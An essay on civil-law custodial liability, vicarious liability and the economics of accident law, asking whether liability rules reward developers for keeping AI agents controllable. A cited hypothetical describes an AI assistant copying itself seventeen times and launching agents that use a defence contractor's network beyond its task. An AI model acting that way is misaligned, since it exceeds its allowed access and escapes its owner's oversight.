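# Custodial Liability and the Incentive to Keep AI Agents Controllable

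## What custodial liability is and what question it raises

Custodial liability is liability for harm done by a thing in the defendant's keeping or a person under the defendant's direction. The owner of a house is liable if a tile slides off the roof onto a parked car, and a parcel company is liable if its driver knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries. Courts hold them liable, even though they didn't do the harm themselves, because they were in charge of the thing or person that did. Courts often decide whom to hold liable by asking who had control.

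Lawyers and legislators now have to decide how such rules apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions without human approval of each one. An agent can order goods, place phone calls or write and run software, and it can harm people who have never heard of the company behind it. If whoever had control has to pay, companies have a reason to consider how much control they want. That might lead them to build agents that people can supervise and stop, but it might also lead them to argue, after an agent does damage, that it was beyond anyone's control.

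### Codes, courts and liability outside contract

These rules come from civil law systems, where the legislature sets out the main rules of private law in a code and courts decide disputes by applying its articles. Common law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, built much of the same law from earlier judgments. *A Primer on the Civil-Law System* (Apple and Deyling, 1995), an introduction for American judges, describes civil law as the dominant tradition in most of Europe, all of Central and South America and parts of Asia and Africa, and as also found in Louisiana, Quebec and Puerto Rico. It traces the tradition to Rome, where the parties chose a lay judge for a single trial and the judgment carried no weight beyond that trial. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian made this practice a principle by declaring that judges should decide by laws and not by examples.

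The Robbins Collection's *The Common Law and Civil Law Traditions* gives the traditional account of civil law, in which the judge establishes the facts and applies the code, while legislators and scholars do more to shape the law. In practice, judges also do a good deal to shape it. Codes were supposed to be clear enough to need no interpretation, and judges at first had no power to interpret them, but according to Stanford University Press' *The Civil Law Tradition*, scholars now see little difference from the common law on this point. This matters a lot for custodial liability because the articles are short. A code may make people liable for things in their keeping without defining "keeping", so the working meaning comes from decades of judgments. Nobody drafted these articles with software in mind, and a court could extend them to an AI agent, or refuse to, without any change to the text.

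All of this is liability outside contract, which English-speaking lawyers call tort. A business that buys an agent can negotiate with the seller over who bears which loss, but a stranger whose records the agent deletes could not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, illustrates the two extremes with a driver who chooses an autonomous car and a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in the treatment. Contract can partly protect the driver, but the patient may have only a tort claim.

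In the European Union, national tort rules still govern much of this liability. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive and later withdrew it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The 2025 study discussed in that article recommended a dedicated regime, which does not yet exist.

### The ladder from proved fault to no fault

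Suppose the roof tile has broken a windscreen. The house owner remembers having the roof checked last spring but cannot find the invoice, and the tile is in pieces. Nobody will ever know whether the roof was in bad repair. The judge must decide anyway, and the result depends on which of three kinds of rule applies.

Under a rule of proved fault, the car's owner has to prove that the house owner was careless. The car's owner has no such proof, so the judge assumes the house owner was not careless, and the car's owner bears the loss.

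Under a rule of presumed fault, the house owner has to prove proper care, which in the example depends on the lost invoice. Escaping liability through such proof is called exculpation. *Art 4:201 PETL* (Steininger, 2023), a paper on a set of model rules called the Principles of European Tort Law, explains that some defendants will pay because they were careless, and others because they could not prove that they had been careful. Such rules typically cover animals and buildings. In Switzerland, the keeper of an animal is liable unless he or she proves all due care in keeping and supervising it, and the German and Austrian codes have comparable provisions on structures.

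Under strict liability, or liability without fault, finding the invoice would not help the house owner, who pays for the windscreen however well the roofer did the job. Some defences may remain. The main one is an external cause, meaning an event outside the defendant's sphere that could be neither foreseen nor resisted, such as a freak storm that strips sound roofs along with bad ones.

The rungs are less distinct than this suggests, and a rule's label can mislead. Steininger gives two examples. In Austria, the keeper of a car is strictly liable but can escape liability by proving that the keeper and any helpers took all the care the circumstances required. A Dutch driver sued by a passenger is liable only for fault, but the courts demand almost superhuman driving, so the supposedly milder rule is harsher in practice. Steininger calls this a lack of honesty in legal practice. Predicting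 how a rule will influence a company therefore requires knowing what the company can prove to escape liability and how often such proof succeeds.

Scholars also disagree about what justifies holding a defendant to a stricter form of liability. Steininger justifies it by the danger of the activity. The model rule lets a court reverse the burden of proof in light of how serious and how likely the possible damage is, and the Italian and Portuguese codes already presume fault when a dangerous activity causes harm. Steininger does not think a victim's difficulty in proving a particular case justifies shifting the burden, though some scholars would shift it where liability would otherwise have little practical effect. The disagreement matters for AI because a common complaint is that victims cannot see why a system acted as it did. On Steininger's view, that complaint alone would not justify shifting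 the burden, and the victim's lawyer would have to show that running the agent was dangerous.

### Things in keeping and persons under direction

The roof tile and the delivery driver illustrate the two families of custodial liability. In the first, a guardian (the French *gardien*, the Italian *custode*) is liable for harm caused by a thing because he or she has the power to use, direct and control it. In the second, called vicarious liability, a principal is liable for a wrong done by someone acting under the principal's direction. The usual example of a principal is an employer.

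The two families work differently because a tile, unlike a driver, cannot be careless. When a tile causes damage, the court looks at the tile, the damage and the guardian. The claim against the parcel company normally starts from what the driver did wrong, for instance running a red light. Legal systems differ in how strictly they then treat the company. French law makes the employer liable without any fault of its own, as Steininger notes, while German law lets the employer avoid liability by proving that it selected and supervised the driver carefully.

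An AI agent does not fit neatly into either category. In law it is a thing, since no legal system treats it as a person who could be sued. But it takes instructions and works out for itself how to carry them out, as a driver would.

### Three meanings of control

Both families depend on control, a word with at least three meanings that courts and legislators tend not to distinguish. For example, a woman asks her neighbour to walk her dog. In the park the neighbour unclips the lead, and the dog runs off and bites a jogger two streets away. Who had control of the dog?

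Who had control of the dog depends on what control means. If it means control actually exercised, nobody had it at the moment of the bite, and the jogger has no one to sue. If it means legal authority to control, the owner had it, since it was her dog and she could have insisted on the lead. If it means the practical ability to have kept control, the neighbour probably had it, since the neighbour only had to leave the lead on.

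European proposals on AI use "control" in more than one of these ways. An expert group advising the Commission wrote in 2019, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that strict liability should lie with "the person who is in control of the risk" and who benefits from the operation. That could refer to whoever was actually running the system or to whoever had the right to run it. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020) recommends strict liability for the party best capable of controlling and managing the risk, which is much closer to the third meaning. Suppose a company lets an agent handle its purchasing overnight with nobody watching, and the agent does some damage. On the third meaning, it is no defence that everyone was asleep, because somebody could have set a spending limit before going home.

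### What makes an agent controllable

AI agents are hard to predict. Herbosch explains why by starting with a vending machine, which gives out a drink because a programmer specified the response to a coin and a button. A spam filter trained on examples instead forms rules that no programmer wrote. A developer who has no idea what an agent will do next may still be able to watch it, restrict it and switch it off, much as the dog's owner can hold the lead without knowing what the dog will do. Unpredictability may even be a reason to hold the company liable. *Forms of Robot Liability*, a book chapter on criminal law, grants that robots may react in unforeseeable ways even if makers and handlers did all they could, but adds that releasing a device without knowing how it will perform is arguably a ground for liability in itself.

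Controllability, then, is the degree to which people can observe, correct and stop an agent while it runs. It comes down to fairly mundane features. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, lists live monitoring dashboards, approval steps for high-risk actions, audit trails and emergency overrides. Limits on what the agent can reach belong on the list too. Three parties can supply these features: the developer, which builds the system; the deployer, which puts it to use; and the host, which provides the computers it runs on. (One company may be all three.)

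| Feature | Developer | Deployer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds the recording of actions into the product | Keeps the records and has someone read them | Records network and machine activity from outside the agent |
| Limits on access | Sets safe defaults and confines the agent to a closed environment | Decides which accounts, passwords and budgets the agent gets | Isolates the machine and blocks outside connections |
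| Human approval | Builds in the pause before risky actions | Chooses which actions need a yes, and staffs the desk | Can require sign-off for extra computing power |
| Working stop function | Builds the halt command; can cut off a model that runs on its own servers | Ends the task and cancels the agent's passwords | Shuts down the machine |

No single party supplies everything in the table. A well-designed approval step is useless if the deployer has told staff to approve everything, and a stop button does little if nobody reads the logs that would show when to press it. The button also has to stop the whole job, including any programs the agent has started on other machines.

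Business decisions also change the table. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer's agent within minutes. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it permanently gives up that power over every copy. Companies largely choose whether to have control over an agent, so a liability rule could influence that choice.

### Two hypotheses and a maxim

One hypothesis, held by Interface, is that liability tied to supervision gives companies a financial reason to supervise their AI agents. Interface's model is British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car drives itself. Its brief proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. At the lowest two, liability stays largely with the user, and at the highest, the developer and provider carry most of it. Interface predicts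 that clear expectations will encourage developers to build dashboards, approval steps and overrides. This is plausible, because a company that expects to pay for damage its agent causes will spend money on preventing it. Where proof of good supervision is a defence, the company will also spend money on that proof.

The rival hypothesis is that if liability depends on control, companies will give up control or deny having had it. On this view, a developer that can halt every copy of its agent from one console exposes itself to lawsuits by keeping that ability. Before any harm occurs, a developer can give up control by leaving out the remote stop function, or by signing contracts that hand all supervision to customers who can't provide it. After the harm, it can deny in court that it had control, which costs less but works better for a company that kept few records.

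Interface assumes that control lost by the user passes to someone further upstream, an assumption the second hypothesis challenges. The assumption is plausible for cars. *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) describes autonomous systems sold as closed bundles of hardware and software, protected against interference by the user. It objects to strict liability for users because this would shift accident costs away from the manufacturers, who hold the control. But manufacturers choose whether to close the bundle, and they might be more willing to sell an open one if closing it made them liable.

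The second hypothesis also has a weakness. Companies want control over their products for reasons unrelated to tort law, such as charging by subscription, pushing out updates and guarding their models against copying. Customers also tend to dislike software they cannot switch off. Liability would have to outweigh these commercial reasons before a developer removed a stop function it already had. Denial sacrifices none of these commercial benefits, so it is perhaps the more likely of the two responses.

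The German tort scholar Gerhard Wagner wrote in 2020 that liability follows control, and that without control there is no liability. These two claims are logically independent. A legal system could hold the party in control liable, as the first claim requires, but reject the second by making a fallback defendant pay whenever nobody was in control.

How much liability the second half excuses depends on which of the three meanings of control it uses. Suppose a developer released an agent with no way to stop it, although adding one would have been cheap. If control means control actually exercised, the developer had none when the harm occurred and owes nothing, so it saved money by leaving out the stop function. If control means the practical ability to have kept control, the developer pays because it left the stop function out.

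## How a liability rule rewards or punishes keeping control

Liability rules partly determine how much money a developer saves by leaving out a stop function. The hope that liability will make AI agents easier to supervise rests on four premises, each open to objection: companies respond to the damages they expect to pay, control features cost money but lower the risk, courts can tell who had control, and companies have the money to pay.

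### Four premises and their weak points

Expected liability is the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. A company minimizing its total costs will spend more on prevention as long as each extra euro reduces its expected liability by more than a euro. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) accepts that the law's choice of defendant hardly matters if both parties could pay any judgment and can bargain easily, because they can then shift liability by contract. If the law makes the deployer liable, for example, the deployer will offer less for an agent it cannot stop, so the developer still loses money. But bargaining only divides the damages that the two companies owe between them. It doesn't help the victim if the rule makes neither company liable, or if the liable one has no money.

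Lawsuits may also deter companies more by harming their reputations than by making them pay damages, according to research cited in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). If that is right, the facts that come out at a trial matter as well as who wins it.

The burden of control features is easy to underestimate because much of it may be lost usefulness. An agent that waits for approval before every payment is slower, and some customers will prefer one that doesn't wait. A liability rule can also lead a developer to choose a less effective feature. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that wants to prevent misuse of a model's hacking capability. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or check customers' identities before giving them a version that refuses less. If the law holds the developer liable for the model's own "negligence", as it would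 for an employee's, the developer has a reason to choose the training even where identity checks would prevent more misuse.

Courts may also struggle to find out who had control. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a batch of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. A court would need to know which agent acted, and for whom, before it could decide who controlled that agent. The paper proposes a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people, whose acts would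 count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. Until a system like this exists, courts applying a rule based on control will have to rely on whatever records the companies kept.

Finally, some companies are "judgment proof", the legal term for a defendant that lacks the money to pay a judgment in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. How much this weakens the incentive to keep control depends on the amounts involved.

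### One agent under four rules

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that might wipe a hospital's records, causing €100 million of harm. Without control features, the chance of this is 10%, so the expected harm is €10 million. Logs, an approval step and a working stop function would together cost €3 million and cut the chance to 2%. The expected harm would then be €2 million, and the total cost €5 million. A developer that had to bear the whole cost would build the features in.

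An actual-control rule makes someone liable only if that person held control when the harm happened. Under this rule, the agent without the features costs the developer nothing, because nobody could control it and so nobody is liable. The controllable agent costs the developer 5, of which 3 is for the features and 2 is expected damages. The developer therefore saves 5 by releasing the uncontrollable agent, but the victims lose 10. If it had released the controllable agent, it would have compensated them in full.

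Courts won't always believe that an agent was beyond control. If they accept the plea with probability q, the uncontrollable agent costs the developer 10(1 − q), and control pays only if that is more than 5, which means that q must be below 0.5. More generally, let h be the harm, c the cost of the features, and p₀ and p₁ the probabilities of harm without and with them. Control then pays if

q < 1 − (c + p₁h) / (p₀h).

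Cheaper features help only to a limited extent. Even if they cost nothing, the threshold rises only to 0.8, because the developer of a controllable agent still expects to pay damages of 2, while the developer of an uncontrollable one usually avoids liability.

So far, the developer with a working stop function could not plead loss of control. If it can, and the plea works just as often, the controllable agent costs 3 + 2(1 − q) and the threshold is 0.625. If the plea nearly always works, both developers nearly always escape liability, and the careful one has spent 3 for almost no benefit.

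A capacity rule holds liable anyone who could reasonably have kept control, whether or not they did. The features cost 3 and prevent expected harm of 8, so a court should readily find them reasonable, and the developer that left them out pays 10. The developer that included them pays 5 if it could still have prevented the remaining accidents, for instance because nobody pressed the button when the logs showed trouble. A strict rule, under which losing control is no defence, gives the same two figures without that condition.

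A supervision-defence rule presumes liability but releases a defendant who proves adequate supervision. The developer without the features cannot prove this and pays 10, while the developer with them pays only their cost of 3 and the victims bear the remaining harm of 2.

| Rule | Developer's cost without the features | Developer's cost with them | What the developer will choose | Loss left with victims |
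|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual-control | 0 | 5 | No features | 10 |
| Capacity | 10 | 5 | Features | 0 |
| Supervision-defence | 10 | 3 | Features | 2 |
| Strict | 10 | 5 | Features | 0 |

The supervision-defence rule gives the developer the strongest reason to build in control, a saving of 7 instead of 5. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, explains why. Under a fault rule, a defendant's expected liability drops to zero once they meet the standard of care, whereas under strict liability more care only makes accidents rarer. The incentive would also persist despite judicial error, unless courts wrongly accepted the defence from developers without the features more than 70% of the time.

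The weakness of the defence is that it covers only precautions a court can verify. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot reconstruct this, so the standard of care cannot include it. A deployer can prove that it had a dashboard and someone on shift, but it is much harder to establish whether that person was paying attention. Under strict liability, the deployer has a reason to worry about attention too, because it pays for accidents caused by inattention.

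### Accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented

The capacity rule and the strict rule differ when no reasonable precaution could prevent some accidents. Suppose this is true of all the accidents that remain after the developer has built in the features. Under the capacity rule the developer owes nothing for those accidents, so the uncontrollable agent costs it 8 and the controllable one 3. Under the strict rule the figures are still 10 and 5. The gap is 5 either way, so both rules give the developer the same reason to build in control, but they differ in how many agents they give it a reason to release.

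Economists distinguish between how carefully someone does something and how much of it they do. In Shavell's basic model, strict liability gets both right, but a fault rule leads to too much of the activity because a careful injurer doesn't pay for the harm that care fails to prevent. Suppose a deployment would earn the developer 4 but cost 5 in total with the control features, so it isn't worth doing. Under the strict rule, the developer would pay the full 5 and so wouldn't deploy. Under the capacity rule, it would pay only 3 and would deploy. The actual-control rule does worst here, because the developer would deploy without controls whenever that earned anything at all, at an expected cost to other people of 10.

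The hardest case is an agent that nobody knows how to control, so the chance of harm stays at 10% however much the developer spends. A strict rule lets the developer release it if it is worth more than 10. Under a capacity rule, the developer pays nothing unless keeping the agent off the market counts as a reasonable way of keeping control.

American lawyers are having much the same argument about negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks negligence cannot deal with behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Courts already reason this way about other products and activities. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or ought to know,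 is too harmful for anyone to use. In 1951 the British judge Lord Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there.

Ramakrishnan also looked for a lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that did plead impossibility would be inviting punitive damages, which American courts add to compensation when conduct is outrageous or reckless. This suggests that q is low before American juries, but the evidence is limited. There have been few such lawsuits, and many of them concern chatbots and suicide, where juries are unlikely to be patient with technical excuses. The plea would also be stronger under a code that expressly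 excuses loss of control.

Strict liability can also prevent worthwhile deployments. Herbosch concludes that AI agents mostly raise problems familiar from existing tort law, but treats the benefits they bring to people who neither build nor run them as a partial exception. Suppose a deployment earns the developer 4, is worth another 3 to such people, and has a total cost of 5. It is worth doing, but the developer would go ahead only under the supervision-defence rule, not the strict one. Defenders of strict liability answer that the government could subsidise useful activities. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for AI models, since a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to switch off any particular capability that is useful to most people but dangerous in the hands of a few. This is a good argument against applying a strict rule to everything an agent can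 do, but a weaker one against using such a rule to encourage controllability, because a developer that does release an agent under a strict rule still saves 5 by making it controllable.

### How much a developer must have to lose

A strict rule gives a developer a financial reason to keep control only if the developer has enough assets. Suppose its assets, A, are less than the harm of 100, so that an accident costs it A. Its expected cost is 0.10A without the features and 3 + 0.02A with them. The features save it money only if 0.08A is greater than 3, so A must be more than 37.5. A company with assets of 30 would release the uncontrollable agent even under a strict rule, because its expected cost would be 3 instead of 3.6.

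The threshold is lower under the supervision-defence rule, where the developer compares 0.10A with a flat 3 and builds in control if A is more than 30. This illustrates a general result of Shavell's 1986 model, that some injurers who would take too little care under strict liability take proper care under a fault rule. Injurers with assets below a certain level take too little care under either rule.

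Shavell's model treats care as effort, which does not reduce the injurer's assets. Control features cost money, and a developer that has spent 3 on them has 3 less for victims to claim. This lowers the strict rule's threshold slightly, to 36.75. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, paying for care in money can reverse Shavell's ranking, so that strict liability produces more care than negligence. The ranking holds in this example because the supervision-defence threshold remains at 30, below the strict rule's.

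The problem is much larger where an agent could cause a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would cut that chance to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million would cut it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer considers only the $5 billion it could lose. Including the risk of that loss, its expected cost is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one. The developer therefore chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for everyone else.

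Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive programmes, but on these figures that is true of only one. If the advanced programme is enough to escape liability, the developer will adopt it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court insists on the comprehensive programme, the developer will do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Its expected loss before taking any precautions is only $100 million, so even complete immunity isn't worth $200 million to it.

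Legislators could require developers to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken care if they can't, while asset requirements may keep poorer companies out of worthwhile activities. In his earlier article, Shavell noted that insurers can cheaply check whether someone has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Insurers of AI agents would probably face the same mix of precautions they can and can't check. An insurer could test a stop function before setting the premium, but would find it much harder to check whether anyone will be watching the logs six months later.

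### Principals who would rather not direct

Companies can also arrange for the liable party to be poor. Sykes shows that if only the worker is liable and cannot pay the full judgment, the worker and the principal together gain the unpaid part multiplied by the probability of the judgment. Suppose a wealthy company gets a small firm with assets of 5 to run the uncontrollable agent, and only the small firm is liable. Victims' expected compensation falls from 10 to 0.5, and the two companies can share the other 9.5.

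Vicarious liability removes this gain by making the principal pay as well. In the literature review *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) reports that the case for it is stronger the less the worker can pay and the better the principal can monitor the work. An AI agent fits this description well, since it owns nothing and software can record its every action. In *The Cost of Delegated Control*, Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi (2002) describe vicarious liability as a way for the legal system to delegate control of people whom damages cannot deter. The principal, rather than the state, monitors them, and somebody has to bear the cost. Compulsory insurance has a similar effect through the insurer.

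The difficulty lies in how the law decides who is a principal. In American law a company is generally liable for the wrongs of its employees but not for those of independent contractors, and the main difference between the two is the company's right to control how they work. *Beyond Master-Servant* (Arlen and MacLeod, 2005) argues that this discourages organisations from taking direct control, even when control would be an efficient way to get people to be careful, and encourages them to hire contractors who are too poor to pay damages. As under the actual-control rule, a company can avoid liability by not taking control. Only the experience of other industries can show how strong this effect is in practice.

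Sykes had already noticed part of the problem in 1984. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, lists ten criteria for deciding whether someone is an employee, starting with how much control the agreement gives the principal. In a footnote, Sykes objects that a principal can escape such a test by agreeing not to control the worker, and that the ability to control is what matters. A test based on ability would be a capacity rule. Sykes adds that a principal may control many details of the work without being able to see whether the worker is taking care. A deployer that writes an AI agent's instructions but has no access to its logs could easily be in this position.

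Extending vicarious liability to AI agents would leave developers with similar ways to avoid liability. Ramakrishnan points out that a model published for anyone to download no longer acts on the developer's behalf, so vicarious liability wouldn't reach the developer even if it had taken no care over the model's safety. A developer could also divide the system up. Suppose a user gives one chatbot clear signs of being suicidal and a week later asks a second chatbot from the same developer about tall buildings nearby, and the second answers without access to the first conversation. Ramakrishnan observes that the developer would be less exposed than if a single chatbot had retained both conversations, though the danger to the user is the same. Ramakrishnan would have courts ask whether the developer acted reasonably, including when it decided to publish the model or split up the memory.

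### Records that help the other side

Logs help a company keep control of its AI agents, but the victim's lawyers may get to read them. Kraakman reports Jennifer Arlen's 1994 argument about corporate crime, which also applies to civil liability. Monitoring reduces a company's expected liability by preventing wrongdoing, but increases it by making any remaining wrongdoing more likely to be discovered. If the second effect is large enough, the company may not monitor at all. Kraakman also reviews 1995 work by Chu and Qian, which found a related problem. When a company is liable only if its employee was negligent, it has a strong reason to keep its monitoring evidence from the court.

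Missing evidence can defeat even a strict rule. Suppose victims can trace the harm to the developer only 40% of the time without logs, and all of the time with logs. Under the strict rule, the uncontrollable agent now costs the developer 4, less than the 5 that the controllable one still costs. The missing evidence has the same effect as a plea of lost control that succeeds 60% of the time.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack. If the attacker used a model running on the developer's servers, the developer's records may show it, but if the attacker downloaded the model, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. Requiring victims to prove the cause therefore gives the developer a reason to make its model downloadable, which is the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan considers this a particular problem for strict liability, because a negligence court can at least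 count the riskier release against the developer.

Records also show what the company knew. A developer that tests for a danger, finds it and releases the agent anyway has created evidence that could support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan expects this to discourage testing and disclosure under strict liability as well as negligence. In the example, though, if victims can always trace the harm, the developer will keep the logs even if they lead courts to triple its damages. When damages are multiplied by m, the controllable agent costs 3 + 2m, which is less than 10 as long as m is below 3.5. The more serious problem is that an agent without logs is hard to trace.

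One remedy is to raise damages to make up for the cases in which victims can't trace the developer. By Shavell's formula, a developer who can be traced only 40% of the time should pay 250 for a harm of 100, which brings its expected cost back to 10. Any damages above 125 would make control the cheaper choice. But this works only if the developer can pay more than 125, and one with assets of 100 would still leave out the control features.

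Kraakman describes other remedies that he and Arlen proposed in 1997. The law could keep the results of internal monitoring out of court, as some laws do for environmental audits, or adjust the penalty so that monitoring doesn't increase what the company expects to pay. It could also combine strict liability with an extra penalty for failing to monitor. For AI agents, this combination looks more promising than keeping monitoring results out of court, since victims may need the logs to show whose agent harmed them. The developer would pay for any harm its agent caused, and more if it had kept no logs.

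Even under a supervision-defence rule, where a company uses its records to prove good supervision, a company that chooses what to record has a reason to be selective. It benefits from logging that a manager approved each payment, but not from logging that an alarm went off and nobody responded, since that would undermine its defence.

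## Who counts as the guardian of a thing

If liability falls on the person in control of a thing, courts need a way to identify that person. French courts have dealt with this question since 1896, in cases about boilers, lorries, ladders and supermarket trolleys. They settled on a three-part test of who has the use, direction and control of the thing.

### From an exploding engine to a stolen car

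The French Civil Code of 1804 had specific rules for only two kinds of dangerous thing, animals and badly maintained buildings. A general sentence just before those rules, now the first paragraph of article 1242, makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a set of lecture notes from the Université d'Orléans, treats the sentence as an announcement of the rules that follow. Whether the drafters meant animals and buildings to be the only cases is still an open question.

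The sentence became a rule in its own right after the engine of a steam tug exploded and killed a crew member named Teffaine. Feldman recounts in *Guissez, Cousin & Oriolle v. Teffaine* that his widow sued the tug's owners, who brought the engine's manufacturer into the case. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that the owners were liable to her because the engine was defective. They could not avoid liability by proving that the manufacturer was to blame or that the defect was hidden. An 1898 statute set separate rules for accidents at work, but according to the online law course UNJF, *Teffaine* began a long line of cases about other things.

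The most important of these was *Jand'heur*, about a lorry that ran over a girl. mafr.fr's *Ch. Réunies, 13 février 1930, Jand'heur*, a teaching note, explains that victims found it very hard to prove fault once machines were causing so much of the damage. In 1930 the Cour de cassation held that a guardian can escape liability only by proving that an external cause made the damage impossible to avoid. Proving that he did nothing wrong, or showing that nobody knows why the accident happened, is not enough. The court still required proof of an external cause in *Dame Pouyanne v. Société anonyme Volcker* (1981).

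The victim still has to show that the thing caused the harm. According to the Université d'Orléans notes, French courts presume this if the thing was moving and hit the victim, as a train or an escalator might. If it was still, the victim has to prove that its position or condition was abnormal, such as a chair left in the middle of a corridor or a glass door that was too fragile. A person who trips on a sound, well-placed staircase has no claim, even if it is clear who the guardian was.

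None of these cases settled what "keeping" meant. That question arose from a car theft in Nancy on the night of Christmas Eve 1929. A doctor named Franck had lent his car to his son, who parked it in the street. A thief took it and ran over and killed a postman the same night. Nobody identified the thief, so the postman's family sued the doctor, arguing that a guardian should bear the risk of theft. In 1936 the Cour de cassation agreed, reasoning that an owner keeps the legal right to control a stolen car. The lower court that reheard the case refused to follow this ruling, and in 1941 the Cour de cassation reversed its position. It now based guardianship on actual power over a thing rather than legal authority, and held that the doctor was no longer the car's guardian because the theft had deprived him of its use, direction and control.

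### How guardianship passes to someone else

French courts presume that the owner of a thing is its guardian. This spares the victim from having to find out who was in charge, which often only the owner knows. To avoid liability, the owner has to prove that guardianship had passed to someone else. Guardianship normally passes as a whole or not at all, so the victim has one guardian to sue. However, courts have accepted joint guardianship of a lawnmower owned by a married couple and of a tree that several people were felling.

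The Université d'Orléans lecture notes define control as the power to give instructions on how to use the thing, such as how to handle a chainsaw. Direction is the power to decide what it is for, such as using a ladder to pick fruit. Lawyers disagree about the importance of the remaining element, use. La Médiation de l'Assurance (2025), the French insurance ombudsman, treats all three as necessary. It considered a policy that excluded damage to property in the customer's keeping, and concluded that merely driving someone else's vehicle did not make the customer its guardian. The Orléans notes argue that the courts leave use out of the test. The person a machine injures is often the worker using it, and if use made him its guardian, he would have nobody to sue.

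The cases are hard to reconcile. In 1999 a supermarket customer became the guardian of his trolley because the shop let him use it freely and gave him no instructions. In 2009 a tourist became the guardian of a hired quad bike because the tourist alone had mastery of it, even though the hire company's employee had chosen the route and come along. In 2008, however, the owner of a ladder remained its guardian while someone else used it in a house under renovation. In a 2020 judgment, the man instructing riders in a parade was not the guardian of a horse that caused an accident, because its owner was riding it and had kept at least its use and control.

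The lecture notes explain the results by who benefits from the use. An employee picking fruit on the employer's ladder and a neighbour who borrows a ladder to mend his own roof have about the same freedom in using it. The employer remains guardian of the first ladder because the picking is for the employer's profit, while the neighbour becomes guardian of the borrowed one because the roof is his. This explanation fits most of the cases, but not a 2022 case that Brochu (2026) describes in *Compte rendu du colloque annuel du Master II Droit des assurances*. A drunk car owner let someone else drive in the owner's interest and sat in the back, and the court held that this was not enough for the owner to remain guardian. The lecture notes are also inconsistent about an employee who takes the company van for a private outing. According to one passage he probably does not become its guardian, but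 according to another he does.

The test can also leave a company more exposed to lawsuits if it supervises customers more closely to keep them safe. The quad company could point to the customer as guardian because its employee did so little. If the employee had been able to slow the bikes by remote control, and had done so during the ride, it would have been harder to argue that the customer alone had mastery. The fruit grower cannot avoid guardianship by supervising less, because an employer remains guardian of the ladder however much freedom the pickers have.

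An owner who hands over a defective thing without a warning may also stay liable as guardian of its structure, though not of its use. In the Cour de cassation's *Civ. 2e, 31 mars 2022, n° 20-22.594* (2022), the owner of a tractor with a faulty starting safety device stayed liable on this basis.

### Guardians who do not understand the thing

A guardian does not have to be competent. In 1964 the Cour de cassation held a driver named Trichard liable as guardian for an accident he caused when he had an epileptic seizure at the wheel. He could not have steered the car and was not to blame for the seizure, but the court reasoned that a passing loss of his faculties was not a cause external to him.

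Twenty years later, the Cour de cassation went further in *Gabillet v. Noye* (1984). A small boy was holding a stick when the improvised see-saw he was sitting on broke, and as he fell the stick put out his friend's eye. His parents argued that nobody can be a guardian without some power of discernment. The court replied that the boy had the use, direction and control of the stick, and that the lower-court judges did not need to ask whether he had discernment.

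These two cases leave little room for a plea of technical incompetence. Suppose the owner of a laundry has never learned to read the pressure gauge on his boiler, and the boiler explodes. He could have hired someone who understood the gauge or stopped using the boiler, and French law treats him as the boiler's guardian even if he didn't know what he was doing. The court in *Teffaine* had already rejected the related excuse that the defect was invisible. If ignorance were a defence, the owner would be better off not learning to read the gauge. Because it isn't, learning can only help him, by preventing an explosion he would have to pay for.

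Incompetence can still affect whether someone becomes a guardian. In 2020 the court ruled on the case of an eleven-year-old boy who had found a gun in a neighbour's basement and injured himself with it. The owners argued that he had become its guardian, but the court held that a child of that age could not be regarded as having acquired direction and control of the gun. According to a comment published by the Conseil national des barreaux, the French bar's national council, the court considered legal rather than physical control, an approach less favourable to owners.

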